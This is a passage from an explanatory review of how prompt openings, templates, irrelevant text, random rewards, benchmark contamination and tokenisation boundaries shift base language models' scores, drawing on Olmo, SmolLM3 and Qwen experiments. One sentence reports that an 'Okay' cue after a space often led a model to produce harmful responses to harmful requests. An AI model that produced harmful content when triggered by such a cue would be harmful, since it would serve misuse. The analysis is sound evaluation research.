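The likely reason is that the model had learned the association before mid-training. The cue already raised accuracy in both Olmo-3-7B and Olmo-3-32B at that point, and mid-training increased the advantage. Before mid-training, Olmo-3-7B also tended to continue "Okay" with a comma and a remark about not being sure, so the first pretraining stage had linked the word to thinking aloud. Wang and colleagues edited only the mid-training mix, which left the earlier link in place.

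Renaming did make the model much less likely to write the word on its own. After the prompt and a blank line, the probability of "Okay" was 0.15 in the base-mix model and about 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the rename-mix model, about 300,000 times lower. In the terms used earlier, p(c | x) fell sharply while p(y | x, c) barely changed. An evaluator who looked only at uncued responses would not have seen that "Okay" was still an effective cue.

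The earlier link only partly explains the surviving cue. The probability of a comma after "Okay" was 0.67 before mid-training and 0.93 in the rename-mix model. The most likely continuation also changed, from a remark about being unsure to "let's see", the same phrase that followed "Chicken". The model seems to have applied what it learned in mid-training to a word that was absent from the mid-training data. Perhaps what the model learns about one word partly carries over to similar words. That would also explain why "Hmm" works even though so few traces begin with it.

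To take the effect away from "Okay", the training text had to give the word a competing use. When prompts ended in "Okay", the redirect-mix model scored 0.2% on MATH-500, 0.1% on GSM8K and zero on the programming tasks. On the factoring problem, it followed "Okay" with an unrelated question about solving an equation, answered that question in one line and stopped. The same model solved 40.1% of MATH-500 after "Chicken". A tester who kept using "Okay" after testing the released Olmo-3-7B would have concluded that this model could do almost no mathematics.

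### A longer run and a second model family

Ten billion tokens is only a tenth of Olmo's mid-training, so Wang and colleagues repeated the renaming on the full 100-billion-token mix. The resulting model scored 76.9% with "Chicken" and 75.1% with "Okay". The Allen Institute's checkpoint from the same stage, trained on the original text, scored 18.2% with "Chicken" and 75.4% with "Okay". The uncued score was again higher after the edit, 58.2% compared with 46.7%. The researchers did not report a 100-billion-token version of the redirect edit.

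They also edited different words in the shorter Olmo runs. Renaming "Alright" to "Duck" raised accuracy with the "Duck" cue from 4.6% to 35.3%. They then replaced the label "Answer:" with "Alright" in a set of flashcards, so that "Alright" came before a one-letter answer. Accuracy with "Alright" fell to 6.5%, while accuracy with "Okay", which they had not edited, was 33.7%. This is good evidence that the redirect edit weakens the targeted word as a cue rather than the model's mathematics in general.

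SmolLM3-3B is a cleaner test, because its designers introduced the reasoning traces only in the last stage of pretraining. Wang and colleagues could therefore edit the traces before the model had trained on any of them. They started from the checkpoint just before that stage, rebuilt the mix from public sources and trained on two billion tokens, only 0.55% of which came from reasoning traces. The rename edit was also much narrower than in Olmo, changing 1,495 paragraph and trace openings in a mix of about 1.7 million documents. In a second set of runs, they raised the traces' share to 10%, closer to their share in Olmo's mix.

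| Supplied opening | Share of traces | Base mix | Rename mix | Redirect mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55% | 5.4% | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| "Okay" | 0.55% | 19.3% | 19.0% | 1.8% |
| "Chicken" | 0.55% | 1.1% | 11.7% | 11.2% |
| None | 10% | 9.5% | 8.7% | 7.5% |
| "Okay" | 10% | 25.1% | 25.9% | 2.4% |
| "Chicken" | 10% | 1.4% | 25.8% | 26.1% |

The MATH-500 scores are low, partly because responses were limited to 3,072 tokens and about half of the cued ones in the 10% runs reached that limit. The pattern is still the same as in Olmo, and here the uncued score hardly changed. "Chicken" became a cue with only 1,495 edited openings but was weaker than "Okay", while in the 10% mix, which had about 27,700, it was about as strong. The number of examples seems to matter, although the 10% mix also contained far more reasoning text.

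SmolLM3 also shows that a cue's effect depends closely on the text just before it. The redirect edit put "Okay" at the start of ordinary paragraphs, not after the special marker that precedes it in the traces. In the resulting model with 10% traces, "Okay" scored 2.4% after a blank line but 25.0% after the marker. The effect evidently comes from a short sequence of tokens, and the same word can have opposite effects depending on whether it follows a blank line or the marker.

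These experiments cover only two model families, Olmo and SmolLM3, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that cue effects may be unusually strong in both because their synthetic traces repeat a few openings so often. They didn't edit Qwen3's training text, so it is only an inference that "Alright," became a cue there in the same way. The failure to find a cue for Llama-3.1-8B fits the explanation but doesn't test it, because that model differs from Olmo in much more than its reasoning traces. Each edited mix had only one training run, so differences of a few points between edited models may be due to chance. The large reversals are much harder to attribute to chance, since they recur with different words and in both families.

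### "Think duck duck goose"

A cue such as "Okay" contains no instruction, but many prompts do, and "think step by step" is the best-known example. Wang and colleagues tested whether an instruction can also get its effect from the company it keeps in training text. They replaced every "step by step" in the 10-billion-token Olmo mix with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, and trained the model as before. For the test, they changed the first line of the RL-Zero template and supplied no opening. These are the MATH-500 scores:

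| First line of the prompt | Original text | Edited text |
|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step." | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| "Think duck duck goose." | 6.4% | 16.5% |

After the edit, the nonsense phrase did at least as well as the real instruction. Results on GSM8K were similar, with scores rising from 4.2% to 18.8% for "duck duck goose" and from 9.5% to 16.0% for "step by step". So a phrase can work as an instruction without meaning "step by step" in ordinary English, if it has appeared in the right places in the training text.

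The experiment supports a weaker conclusion about instructions than the "chicken" experiment does about openings. It didn't test a neutral first line, so we can't tell how much "step by step" helped the original model. The strange phrase may have confused that model, in which case part of the rise from 6.4% to 16.5% came from the phrase becoming familiar. The scores are also low, and the original model's scores with the two phrases differed by only about six points.

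The contrast between association and meaning is itself doubtful here, because the edit replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" wherever it appeared. A person who read only the edited text would correctly learn that "duck duck goose" means "one step at a time" in that text. The model may have learned a new synonym in much the same way. The result is evidence that the instruction's effect comes from training text, but it doesn't show how much of the instruction's content the model uses.

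Well before this experiment, Webson and Pavlick (2021) questioned whether models understand instructions. For *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, they wrote more than 30 templates for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some described the task properly, some described a different task, and some inserted an irrelevant sentence, such as a warning about boiling bonito flakes for too long. The models ranged from 235 million to 175 billion parameters. Most learned from a few examples by updating their weights, while GPT-3, the largest, read the examples in its prompt.

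With a few examples, models did about as well with irrelevant sentences as with proper instructions. Misleading instructions gave mixed results, and which ones lowered scores varied by model. With no examples, T0++, a model tuned on many written instructions, scored 78% when the prompt asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as when it properly asked whether the second sentence followed from the first. A model that had judged grammar would have scored about 53%.

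Webson and Pavlick concluded that the models were not just ignoring their prompts, because templates with no added text generally did much worse. The answer words also mattered a great deal. After 32 training examples, the smallest model scored 22 points higher with "yes" for "follows" and "no" for "doesn't follow" than with the words swapped. T0++ was a partial exception to the overall pattern, because without examples it did better on average with proper instructions than with any other type of template.

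In both studies, a prompt can help for reasons other than what it tells a human reader, but the effect of an arbitrary phrase differs. In the older models, an irrelevant sentence often worked without any special training, whereas "duck duck goose" scored about half as much as "step by step" until the edit put it in the training text. The tasks may explain this, since choosing between two answers after seeing examples depends much less on the prompt than writing out a solution does. All of Webson and Pavlick's models date from 2021 or earlier, so their results are better read as evidence about older models than about current instruction-tuned ones.

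### Comparing responses with training documents

The data edits show that training text can create a cue. Wang and colleagues also looked for this link inside the model by comparing its hidden states while it writes with its hidden states while it reads training documents. A hidden state is a long list of numbers that represents the text so far, and every layer of a transformer produces one at each token. They used the states from layer 24 of 32 in Olmo-3-7B.

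They first collected 48,496 hidden states from 12,738 documents in eight groups, including reasoning traces, textbook-style mathematics, short questions and answers, code, and web pages. They then took states from the model's responses, at the end of the cue and at every eighth token after it. For each one, they found the ten most similar document states by cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

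which depends on the direction of the two lists and ignores their size. The result is the share of those ten neighbours that comes from each group. To check the method, the researchers used the neighbours of each document state to guess which group it came from. The guess was right 67% of the time, much better than the one in eight expected by chance, but too unreliable to place much weight on small differences.

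The opening "Okay" moved the responses towards reasoning traces, "To" towards textbook-style mathematics, and "Answer" towards short questions and answers. Similarly, in the renaming experiment, 36% of neighbours came from reasoning traces when the base-mix model was given the "Chicken" cue. In the rename-mix model, the same cue gave 79%, which was level with "Okay" in the base-mix model.

Similarity to reasoning text doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The "Problem" opening, which scores only 6.3% on MATH-500, moved responses towards a group called meta-reasoning, which Ettinger and colleagues list separately from the reasoning traces. After this opening, the model listed steps without carrying them out, as a document about how to approach a problem might. This is consistent with the association account, which predicts what kind of text follows an opening, not whether that text reaches an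 answer. A researcher therefore can't find good cues just by looking for hidden states that resemble reasoning.

The measure can also miss large differences in behavior. In the test with harmful requests, "Okay" after a space and "Okay" after a blank line both moved responses towards reasoning traces on average, but only the form with the space often led to harmful responses. Looking at positions separately does show a difference at the end of the opening, where reasoning traces supplied all the neighbours for the blank-line form but only a quarter for the form with the space.

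A token's effect also depends on the surrounding text. When Olmo-3-7B began a paragraph with "Okay" in its own mathematics responses, reasoning traces made up all of the nearest neighbours at that word and 77% of them 255 tokens later. When the model read web documents with a paragraph beginning with "Okay", the share was 79% at the word and 5% within eight tokens. The two cases aren't strictly comparable, because the model wrote the text after "Okay" in the first and the web authors wrote it in the second. Still, the quick drop is what one would expect from Bayes' rule. A mathematics prompt makes a reasoning trace fairly likely before "Okay" appears, while a web article makes one unlikely, and a few more words of ordinary prose are enough to rule it out.

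## Templates and added sentences on Qwen base models

Researchers have studied longer additions to the prompt mostly on Qwen2.5, a family of open models that Alibaba released in 2024. The math base models Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B became common starting points for open research on reinforcement learning, so how they respond to prompts affects many published results.

### Removing the template

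*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of presenting a question. The R1 template, from DeepSeek's work on reinforcement learning, describes a conversation in which an assistant reasons before it answers, and ends with a tag that opens the reasoning. The Qwen-Math template puts chat markers around the question and adds an instruction to reason step by step and give a boxed answer. The third option uses no template, so the model receives only the question.

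Six base models received 500 questions from the MATH training set, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response was an attempt to answer the question, correct or not. The Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every bare question. Llama-3.1-8B and the two DeepSeek models tried more often with the R1 template. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 685 billion parameters, tried to answer bare questions least often.

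The next table gives accuracy for the two mathematical Qwen models. The average covers the mathematics tests MATH-500, AIME 2024, AMC, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. The models always chose the most probable next token (greedy decoding) and wrote up to 3,000 tokens.

| Prompt | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, average | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 21.2% | 7.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
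| Qwen-Math template | 33.0% | 24.2% | 50.6% | 26.5% |
| Four solved examples | 50.4% | 19.7% | 61.6% | 23.8% |
| No template | 61.8% | 33.1% | 69.0% | 38.2% |

Liu and colleagues summarise this as an improvement of about 60% from using no template. This is a relative gain over prompting with four solved examples. The 7B model's average rose from 23.8% to 38.2%, or 14.4 percentage points. Its MATH-500 score rose by only 7.4 points, or 12% in relative terms. Its published AIME 2024 score with no template is 0.2, which looks like a misprint for 20.0, because only 20.0 gives the stated average.

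The zeros in the first row can't measure mathematical ability, since the same model solves 69% of MATH-500 without a template. The R1 template may lead the 7B model to write some other kind of text, or the grader may fail to find its answers. Either way, an evaluator who used only this template would rank the 7B model below the 1.5B one.

Liu and colleagues propose that the training text explains this. Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining included question-and-answer pairs from chat data. They suggest that Alibaba may have joined each question q directly to its answer o, with no template between them, and trained the model to maximise log p(q, o). A bare question would then look like the start of a familiar kind of document that usually continues with a worked answer. This would also explain why, in Wang and colleagues' tests, the best openings added only two or three points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score.

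It is still a hypothesis that training on joined questions and answers makes a model do better on bare questions. Liu and colleagues trained a small Llama model on such text, and reinforcement learning then improved it much more than it improved the original model. But they used the R1 template during reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show how the model would do on bare questions. Editing the training text, as in the "chicken" experiment, would test the hypothesis directly.

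### Reinforcement learning from a mismatched template

A template poorly suited to the base model also makes later training look more effective. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with reinforcement learning under each of the three prompts, using four question sets that ranged from 2,000 basic algebra questions to 57,000 varied ones. With a suitable question set, the model averaged about 40% on the five tests under every prompt, so a lower starting score meant a larger gain.

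From the starting averages in the table above, the gain is about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with the Qwen-Math template and 7 with no template. The trained models are about equally good, so most of the difference between 7 and 32 points comes from the R1 template's poor fit with the base model. Liu and colleagues write that the template destroys the ability and reinforcement learning then rebuilds it. "Hides" would be more accurate than "destroys", because the template doesn't change the weights, and removing it restores the score.

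Results from different sets of training questions support this reading. Under the R1 template, where the model had the most to recover, training on a narrow set of questions gave a lower final score. Under the Qwen-Math template, training on GSM8K nearly doubled accuracy and gave the best final score, even though its grade-school questions are much easier than the test problems. Such easy questions can't have taught the model much competition mathematics, so training on them more likely made it use methods it already had.

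### A sentence about Python and a passage of Latin

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its solutions to mathematics problems, even though nothing runs the code and the model has to write down the result itself. This behavior, which they call code reasoning, appeared in about 65% of the model's responses to MATH-500. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for responses without it.

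If the habit causes the higher accuracy, a prompt that asks for code should raise the score. In a post about the paper, the Spurious Rewards team reported that adding "Let's solve this using Python." raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 24.2 points and that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 15.0. The team then replaced the usual prompt with meaningless placeholder Latin that had a slot for the question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.4 points higher on MATH-500 with this prompt than with Qwen's default prompt. The Latin prompt also outscored two prompts that other research groups had used for the same purpose.

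The formula for accuracy as a sum over openings also works for kinds of response, so we can use it to check the code explanation. With 65% of responses containing code, the expected score is 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0, or 49.4%, which matches the score Shao and colleagues report before training. If every response contained code and nothing else changed, the score would rise by 11.5 points to 60.9%. Adding the Latin raised the score by 19.4 points, so even if it made the model write code every time, that would account for only a little over half of the gain. The estimate is rough because the model may choose code more often on certain kinds of problem, and forcing it to use code on the others could give a different accuracy.

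The Latin may help because it replaces a default prompt that suits this base model badly, in which case its content hardly matters. This simpler explanation fits the numbers better, since adding 19.4 points to 49.4% gives about 69%, which is what Liu and colleagues measured with no template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also list *Spurious Rewards* among papers whose reported scores disagree with official or standardised ones. The Python sentence asks for something the model does well, so it may help for a different reason.

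### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues' main experiment changed the reward instead of the prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with the usual reward for a correct answer, and again with each of four worse ones. These are the gains on MATH-500 over the starting score of 49.4%:

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
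| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin flip) | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |

A coin flip contains no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned mathematics from it. During this training, the share of responses with code rose from 65% to over 90%. Shao and colleagues conclude that the training brought out a habit the model already had, much as the Python sentence does. With rewards of this kind, the Llama and Olmo 2 models they tried nearly always improved little or got worse.

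In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards push a model in a particular direction because of clipping in GRPO, the training algorithm. Clipping applies when the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one goes outside a set range, for example 0.8 to 1.2. Inside the range, random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, but outside it GRPO drops the pushes that would take the ratio further away and keeps those that bring it back.

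*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example of how this favours tokens that are already likely. For a token with an old probability of 0.85, the range is 0.68 to 1.02. The probability can fall below 0.68 and get pushed back up, but it can't exceed 1, so it never reaches the upper limit, above which the algorithm would push it down. On average it drifts upward. A token that starts at 0.5 can cross both of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so it doesn't drift. Random rewards can therefore make a common habit more common, even though they carry no information about whether the habit is good.

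*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, cites work that finds the clipping bias too small to provide a training signal and reports gains on models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes updates under random rewards as mainly changing the model's entropy, or how widely it spreads probability over possible tokens. The review treats the cause of the gains as an open question.

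The default prompt also helps explain the gain from random rewards. That gain of 21.4 points takes the model to 70.8%, while Wu and colleagues measured 72.2% for the untrained model on bare questions. They conclude that the apparent gains largely reflect adaptation to the template. On this reading, random rewards recover ability that the template was hiding. Rewarding the correct answer raised the score to 78.5%, and rewarding the model's own most common answer raised it to 76.5%, both above the untrained model's score on bare questions.

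### Searching for irrelevant prompts that help

The Latin text was a single prompt tested on a single model. *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) searched systematically for irrelevant prompts that raise scores. Qwen3.5-27B wrote 24 candidate system prompts about personas, rituals or styles of speech. A filter rejected any that contained words related to the task, such as "number", "compute" and "proof" for mathematics. The program then ran three rounds in which it scored the candidates on labelled questions, kept the best five and had Qwen3.5-27B write 24 variations. It used a separate set of questions to choose the winner.

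The search covered four models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters and seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine and story-based reasoning. At least one of the models, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, was chat-tuned, and the method depends on system prompts, so these results are not evidence about base models. The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks. The middle column gives results for the best of seven well-known general prompts, such as an instruction to think step by step. The last column gives results for PromptWizard, a program that optimises prompts for a particular task.

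| Model | Irrelevant prompt | Best general prompt | PromptWizard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 42.7% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.7% | 37.9% | 34.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 57.8% | 49.4% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 73.2% | 60.1% | 68.0% |

On the two small models, an irrelevant prompt did about as well as a sensible one. On the two larger models, it did much better than any of the general prompts, although those were not chosen by search. PromptWizard is the fairer comparison, and the irrelevant prompts beat it on three of the four models.

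The scores suggest a less surprising explanation, which is that a prompt could gain many points just by making the answer short or easy to find. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct scored between 13% and 29% on MATH-500 with the general prompts and 38.7% with the irrelevant one, but Wang and colleagues measured 92.1% for the same model with its own chat template. Something in the set-up, perhaps a limit on length or strict matching of answers, must be discarding many correct solutions. The search also encouraged prompts that shorten the answer, because its instructions were to find prompts that require a direct answer.

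Two further results support the same conclusion. When Batorski and colleagues used Olmo's medical prompt on GSM8K, accuracy was 14.2%, compared with 89.7% for the prompt they had found for GSM8K. The medical questions are multiple-choice, so a prompt that suits them may well produce answers in the wrong form for arithmetic. They also tried gibberish prompts with only enough English to set the answer's format. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, these did about as well as the readable prompts. They take this as evidence that a prompt's structure can steer a model even when the prompt has no coherent meaning. The few English words about the answer's format may also explain most of the result.

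### Whether Qwen had already seen the test

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5 often remembers the answers to MATH-500 problems because the problems and their solutions were in its training text, which is called data contamination. If so, a template, an added sentence or a random reward would affect whether the model recalls an answer. The explanations so far all assume that the model works out its answers.

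Their test cuts a problem short and has the model continue it. One MATH-500 problem asks for how many whole numbers n above 1 a certain power of two is a perfect nth power. Given only the first 40% of the question, which doesn't include the power of two, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest word for word and then answered correctly.

Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models scored 0.0% on LiveMathBench, whose problems appeared in May 2025, after the release of Qwen2.5. Guessing the endings can't explain such a large difference between Qwen2.5-Math-7B's two scores, so this is strong evidence that the model saw many MATH-500 problems in training.

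In a second comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the same truncated problems and Llama-3.1-8B to 2.4%. This comparison is weak because the Llama model solved only 1.6% of the complete problems without a template, so its low score on the truncated ones is almost no evidence about memory. The chat-tuned version of the same Llama model solved 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of the truncated ones. Its 15.0% is a better guide to how often a capable model gets credit on a truncated problem, and Qwen's 53.6% is still far above it.

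The base version of Qwen3-14B also shows signs of memorization. It completed 43.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems and a third of those from AIME 2024, but none from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. Wang and colleagues' largest gains with "Alright," on this model were on AMC 23 and AIME 2024, so some of those gains could come from better recall.

### What recall can and cannot explain

Recall explains why Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores so well on MATH-500 compared with other base models of its size, and it may also explain part of the gain from random rewards. On AIME 2024, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each added 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than any of the models, rewards for anything other than the correct answer changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

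Wu and colleagues used a program to generate long arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at a time. Correct rewards raised accuracy steadily. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step expressions, and these mostly disappeared at ten steps. The researchers conclude that contamination explains the earlier results, rather than Qwen's strength in mathematics.

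The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Long arithmetic with many decimal places differs from competition mathematics in more than novelty. Writing Python code without running it may help a model set up a geometry problem, but it won't help much with an exact division. An explanation based on habits would therefore also predict little gain on this test.

Recall alone can't explain the effect of templates, because a template can't change what the model has memorized, only whether the model uses it. If the template worked mainly by blocking recall, removing it should help on old tests and make little difference on new ones. Wu and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over 16 responses per problem, allow a rough check of this.

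| Test | Problems completed from the first 60% | Accuracy with chat template | Accuracy without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 48.8% | 68.5% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 35.3% | 49.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 11.5% | 18.3% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 8.9% | 11.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 5.8% | 9.5% |

Removing the template raises accuracy by far more percentage points on the tests the model seems to remember, but the relative gain is about as large on the others. Accuracy rises by 40% on MATH-500, 65% on LiveMathBench and 94% on AIME 2025. LiveMathBench and AIME 2025 have only 100 and 30 problems, and the scores are low, so these ratios are uncertain. Still, accuracy rises on all six tests, which is hard to explain if the template only blocks recall.

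The cue effect in Olmo doesn't depend on recall either, since the "chicken" experiment created a new cue without adding any documents. For Qwen, recall and habit may both contribute, since a prompt that triggers a familiar kind of solution could also trigger a memorized one.

Changing the numbers in MATH-500 problems would distinguish the two explanations better than using a different test. Each altered problem would keep its wording and roughly its difficulty but have a new answer. An evaluator would run the same base model on both versions with each prompt: the default template, the bare question, the Python sentence and the Latin. If a prompt works by improving recall, its gain should mostly vanish on the altered problems, and many of the wrong answers there should match the original answers. If it works by bringing out a way of solving problems, the gain should be about the same on both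 versions.

An easier version of this test reuses the existing problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed about 273 of the 500 truncated problems exactly and failed on the other 227. Comparing each prompt's gain on the two groups would show whether the gain is concentrated in the problems the model remembers. This is less conclusive, because the remembered problems may also be easier or more typical, and a model can remember a solution without being able to recite the question.

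## Trailing spaces and prompts that stop inside a token

The openings, templates and added sentences described so far change a score by making one kind of text more likely than another. The end of a prompt can also change a score through tokenization. A tokenizer converts the prompt's characters into tokens before the model processes them, and one extra space at the end can produce a token sequence that almost never occurs in training text.

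### How one space changes the tokens

A tokeniser, the program that converts text to tokens, usually first splits the text before each space. A token can therefore begin with a space, but a token that contains a word can't end with one. In the Llama 3.1 tokeniser, "D" is token 35 and " D", with a space in front, is token 423.

Many multiple-choice tests end the prompt with "Answer:" and expect a letter next. The same nine characters, "Answer: D", can reach the model in two ways:

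| What the evaluator converts to tokens | Tokens the model receives |
|---|---|
| "Answer: D" as one string | "Answer", ":", " D" |
| "Answer: " first, then "D" | "Answer", ":", " ", "D" |

In ordinary text, this tokeniser joins the space after the colon to the letter that follows, so the model has learned to predict the single token " D" there. A letter hardly ever follows a separate space token in training text, but a digit often does, because the tokeniser keeps the space before a number as its own token. An evaluator who ends the prompt with "Answer: " therefore asks for a letter where the model has learned to predict something else.

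### What the evaluator wants and what the model computes

Let s be the characters of the prompt and t some characters that might come next. The evaluator wants the probability that a text beginning with s continues with t:

P(t | s) = P(text begins with s + t) / P(text begins with s)

The model computes something narrower. It receives encode(s), the one token sequence that the tokeniser produces for s, and returns probabilities for the token after that. The result can be badly wrong when converting s and t separately gives different tokens from converting them together:

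encode(s) + encode(t) ≠ encode(s + t)

*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the partial token problem and illustrates it with Llama-3.2-1B. The prompt is "natural language processin", without the final "g". The tokeniser turns the complete word into the single token " processing", but splits the unfinished word into " process" and "in". After those two tokens, the model gives "g" a probability of only 0.002. In training text, "g" never follows that pair, because the tokeniser would have used " processing" instead.

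Two more of their figures show how far off 0.002 is. After "natural language", the model gives " processing" a probability of 0.788 and the pair " process", "in" a probability of 0.0000135. Almost all texts that begin with "natural language processin" therefore continue with "g", and the formula above gives "g" a probability of more than 0.999. The model's probabilities do favor the right text, but a prompt that ends with the tokens " process", "in" excludes the token " processing".

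English prompts that end with a complete word and no trailing space mostly avoid the problem. Chat templates also avoid it, because their special tokens separate the prompt from the response. Ending a prompt with a space or partway through a token is therefore more likely to hurt a base model than its chat-tuned version.

### Prompts that end on a whole word but inside a token

A prompt can end at a natural stopping place and still stop inside a token. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a tokeniser may put the end of one word and the start of the next in the same token. Xu and colleagues found that 14% to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese Wikipedia fell inside a token, depending on the tokeniser. For boundaries within German compounds, the range was 3% to 38%. In code, tokenisers often join neighbouring punctuation marks. For six of the seven tokenisers tested, at least half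 of the boundaries after a punctuation mark fell inside a token.

To measure the damage, Xu and colleagues gave each model a sentence or a piece of code, asked for an exact copy, and supplied the first part of the copy. One version of the prompt stopped at a word or punctuation boundary inside a token. The other stopped slightly earlier, where that token began. The model only had to continue copying, and these are the shares of correct continuations:

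| Model | Text | Prompt ends inside a token | Prompt ends before the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Chinese | 15.4% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | German | 16.4% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Code | 5.1% | 88.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | German | 27.1% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Code | 5.2% | 99.2% |
| Olmo-2-7B | German | 22.4% | 85.2% |
| Olmo-2-7B | Code | 6.7% | 99.3% |

For Qwen3-32B in Chinese, the log-probability of the correct next token fell by about 7.5 on average. With natural logarithms, that makes the token about 1,800 times less probable. Larger models did no better than smaller ones and sometimes did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that a larger model has learned more thoroughly how its tokeniser usually splits text, so it gives the correct continuation a lower probability.

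These losses apply only to prompts that end inside a token, because the researchers selected only such prompts for the test. The task also counts some reasonable continuations as errors. Models often added a space or skipped a character, but sometimes a model wrote a different word with the same meaning, which would not lower its score in most other tasks.

Xu and colleagues reconcile the findings with earlier work, in which models interpreted words that researchers had split into unusual tokens, such as "cat" spelled out letter by letter. They explain that reading an unusual split is a different task from writing one. A model can identify "processin" as most of a word and still give almost no probability to the token that would complete it.

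Punctuation can cause the same problem in an English mathematics prompt. If an evaluator adds only the missing full stop to the RL-Zero template, the prompt ends partway through a token, because Olmo has a single token for a full stop followed by a blank line. The model is then less likely to write the blank line that usually leads to "Okay", so adding the full stop could help less than expected or even lower the score. Wang and colleagues' cue avoids this by supplying the full stop and the blank line together.

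### Backing up, or summing over token sequences

When a trailing space is the only problem, the evaluator can simply delete it. Other cases need a change to how the program samples. The simpler method, token healing, has three steps:

1. Remove the last token from the prompt and keep a record of its characters.
2. Run the model on the shortened prompt, allowing only tokens that agree with the removed characters.
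3. Once the new tokens have reproduced those characters, let the model continue normally.

When a prompt ends with "Answer: ", token healing removes the space, leaving "Answer:", and allows only tokens that begin with a space. The model can then choose " D". The method needs no extra runs of the model, but backing up by one token isn't always enough. In the earlier example, removing "in" leaves " process", and the model still can't choose the single token " processing", because that token starts where " process" does.

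An exact method considers every token sequence that could underlie the prompt. A sequence v covers s if its text begins with s and its last token reaches or passes the end of s. Let C(s) be the set of sequences that cover s, restricted to those the tokeniser could produce. The probability of a text beginning with s is then a sum:

P(text begins with s) = Σ_{v ∈ C(s)} P(v)

Dividing the same sum for s + t by this one gives the probability the evaluator wanted. ByteSampler, one of the exact methods, generates text by arranging the covering sequences in a tree, choosing a path through it according to the model's probabilities, and then sampling normally. The chosen sequence may extend past the prompt's last character, so the prompt doesn't have to end at a token boundary.

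Xu and colleagues tried both repairs on Qwen3-32B, using the prompts that ended inside a token:

| Method | Chinese | German | Code | Extra model runs per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 16.4% | 5.1% | 0 |
| Token healing | 99.1% | 83.2% | 94.1% | 0 |
| ByteSampler | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.65 to 1.17 |

A response to a mathematics problem can take thousands of model runs, so one more adds negligible computation. The software is a bigger obstacle, because the evaluator needs access to the model's token probabilities and control over which tokens the program may sample. Perfect scores on a copying task don't guarantee a perfect benchmark run, but they do show that the errors came from the prompt boundary, since the weights and the text of the prompt stayed the same.

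Another option is to prepare the model during training. DeepSeek's developers randomly split some tokens made of several punctuation marks while training DeepSeek-V3, so that the model would also learn from less common sequences. They did not publish a comparison with a model trained without these splits.

### The space after "Answer:"

Published multiple-choice tests differ in where they put the space after "Answer:". Some include it in the prompt and compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". Others put it at the start of each answer and compare " A", " B", " C" and " D". One argument for including it in the prompt is that the letters then match the tokens in the list of options above. Putting it in the answer gives the tokens the tokeniser would normally produce.

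*Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two methods on 15 open models, with 2.7 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy on MMLU was higher for all 15 when the space belonged to the letter's token. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points, and all but two were statistically significant. The table shows some of the zero-shot results:

| Model | Space in the prompt | Space in the letter's token |
|---|---|---|
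| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 67.3% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.3% | 58.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% |

Moving the space changed the top model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B, though less than a point separated them either way. Gemma 3 4B Instruct led its base model by 1.2 points with the space in the prompt, but the two scored about the same with the space in the letter's token.

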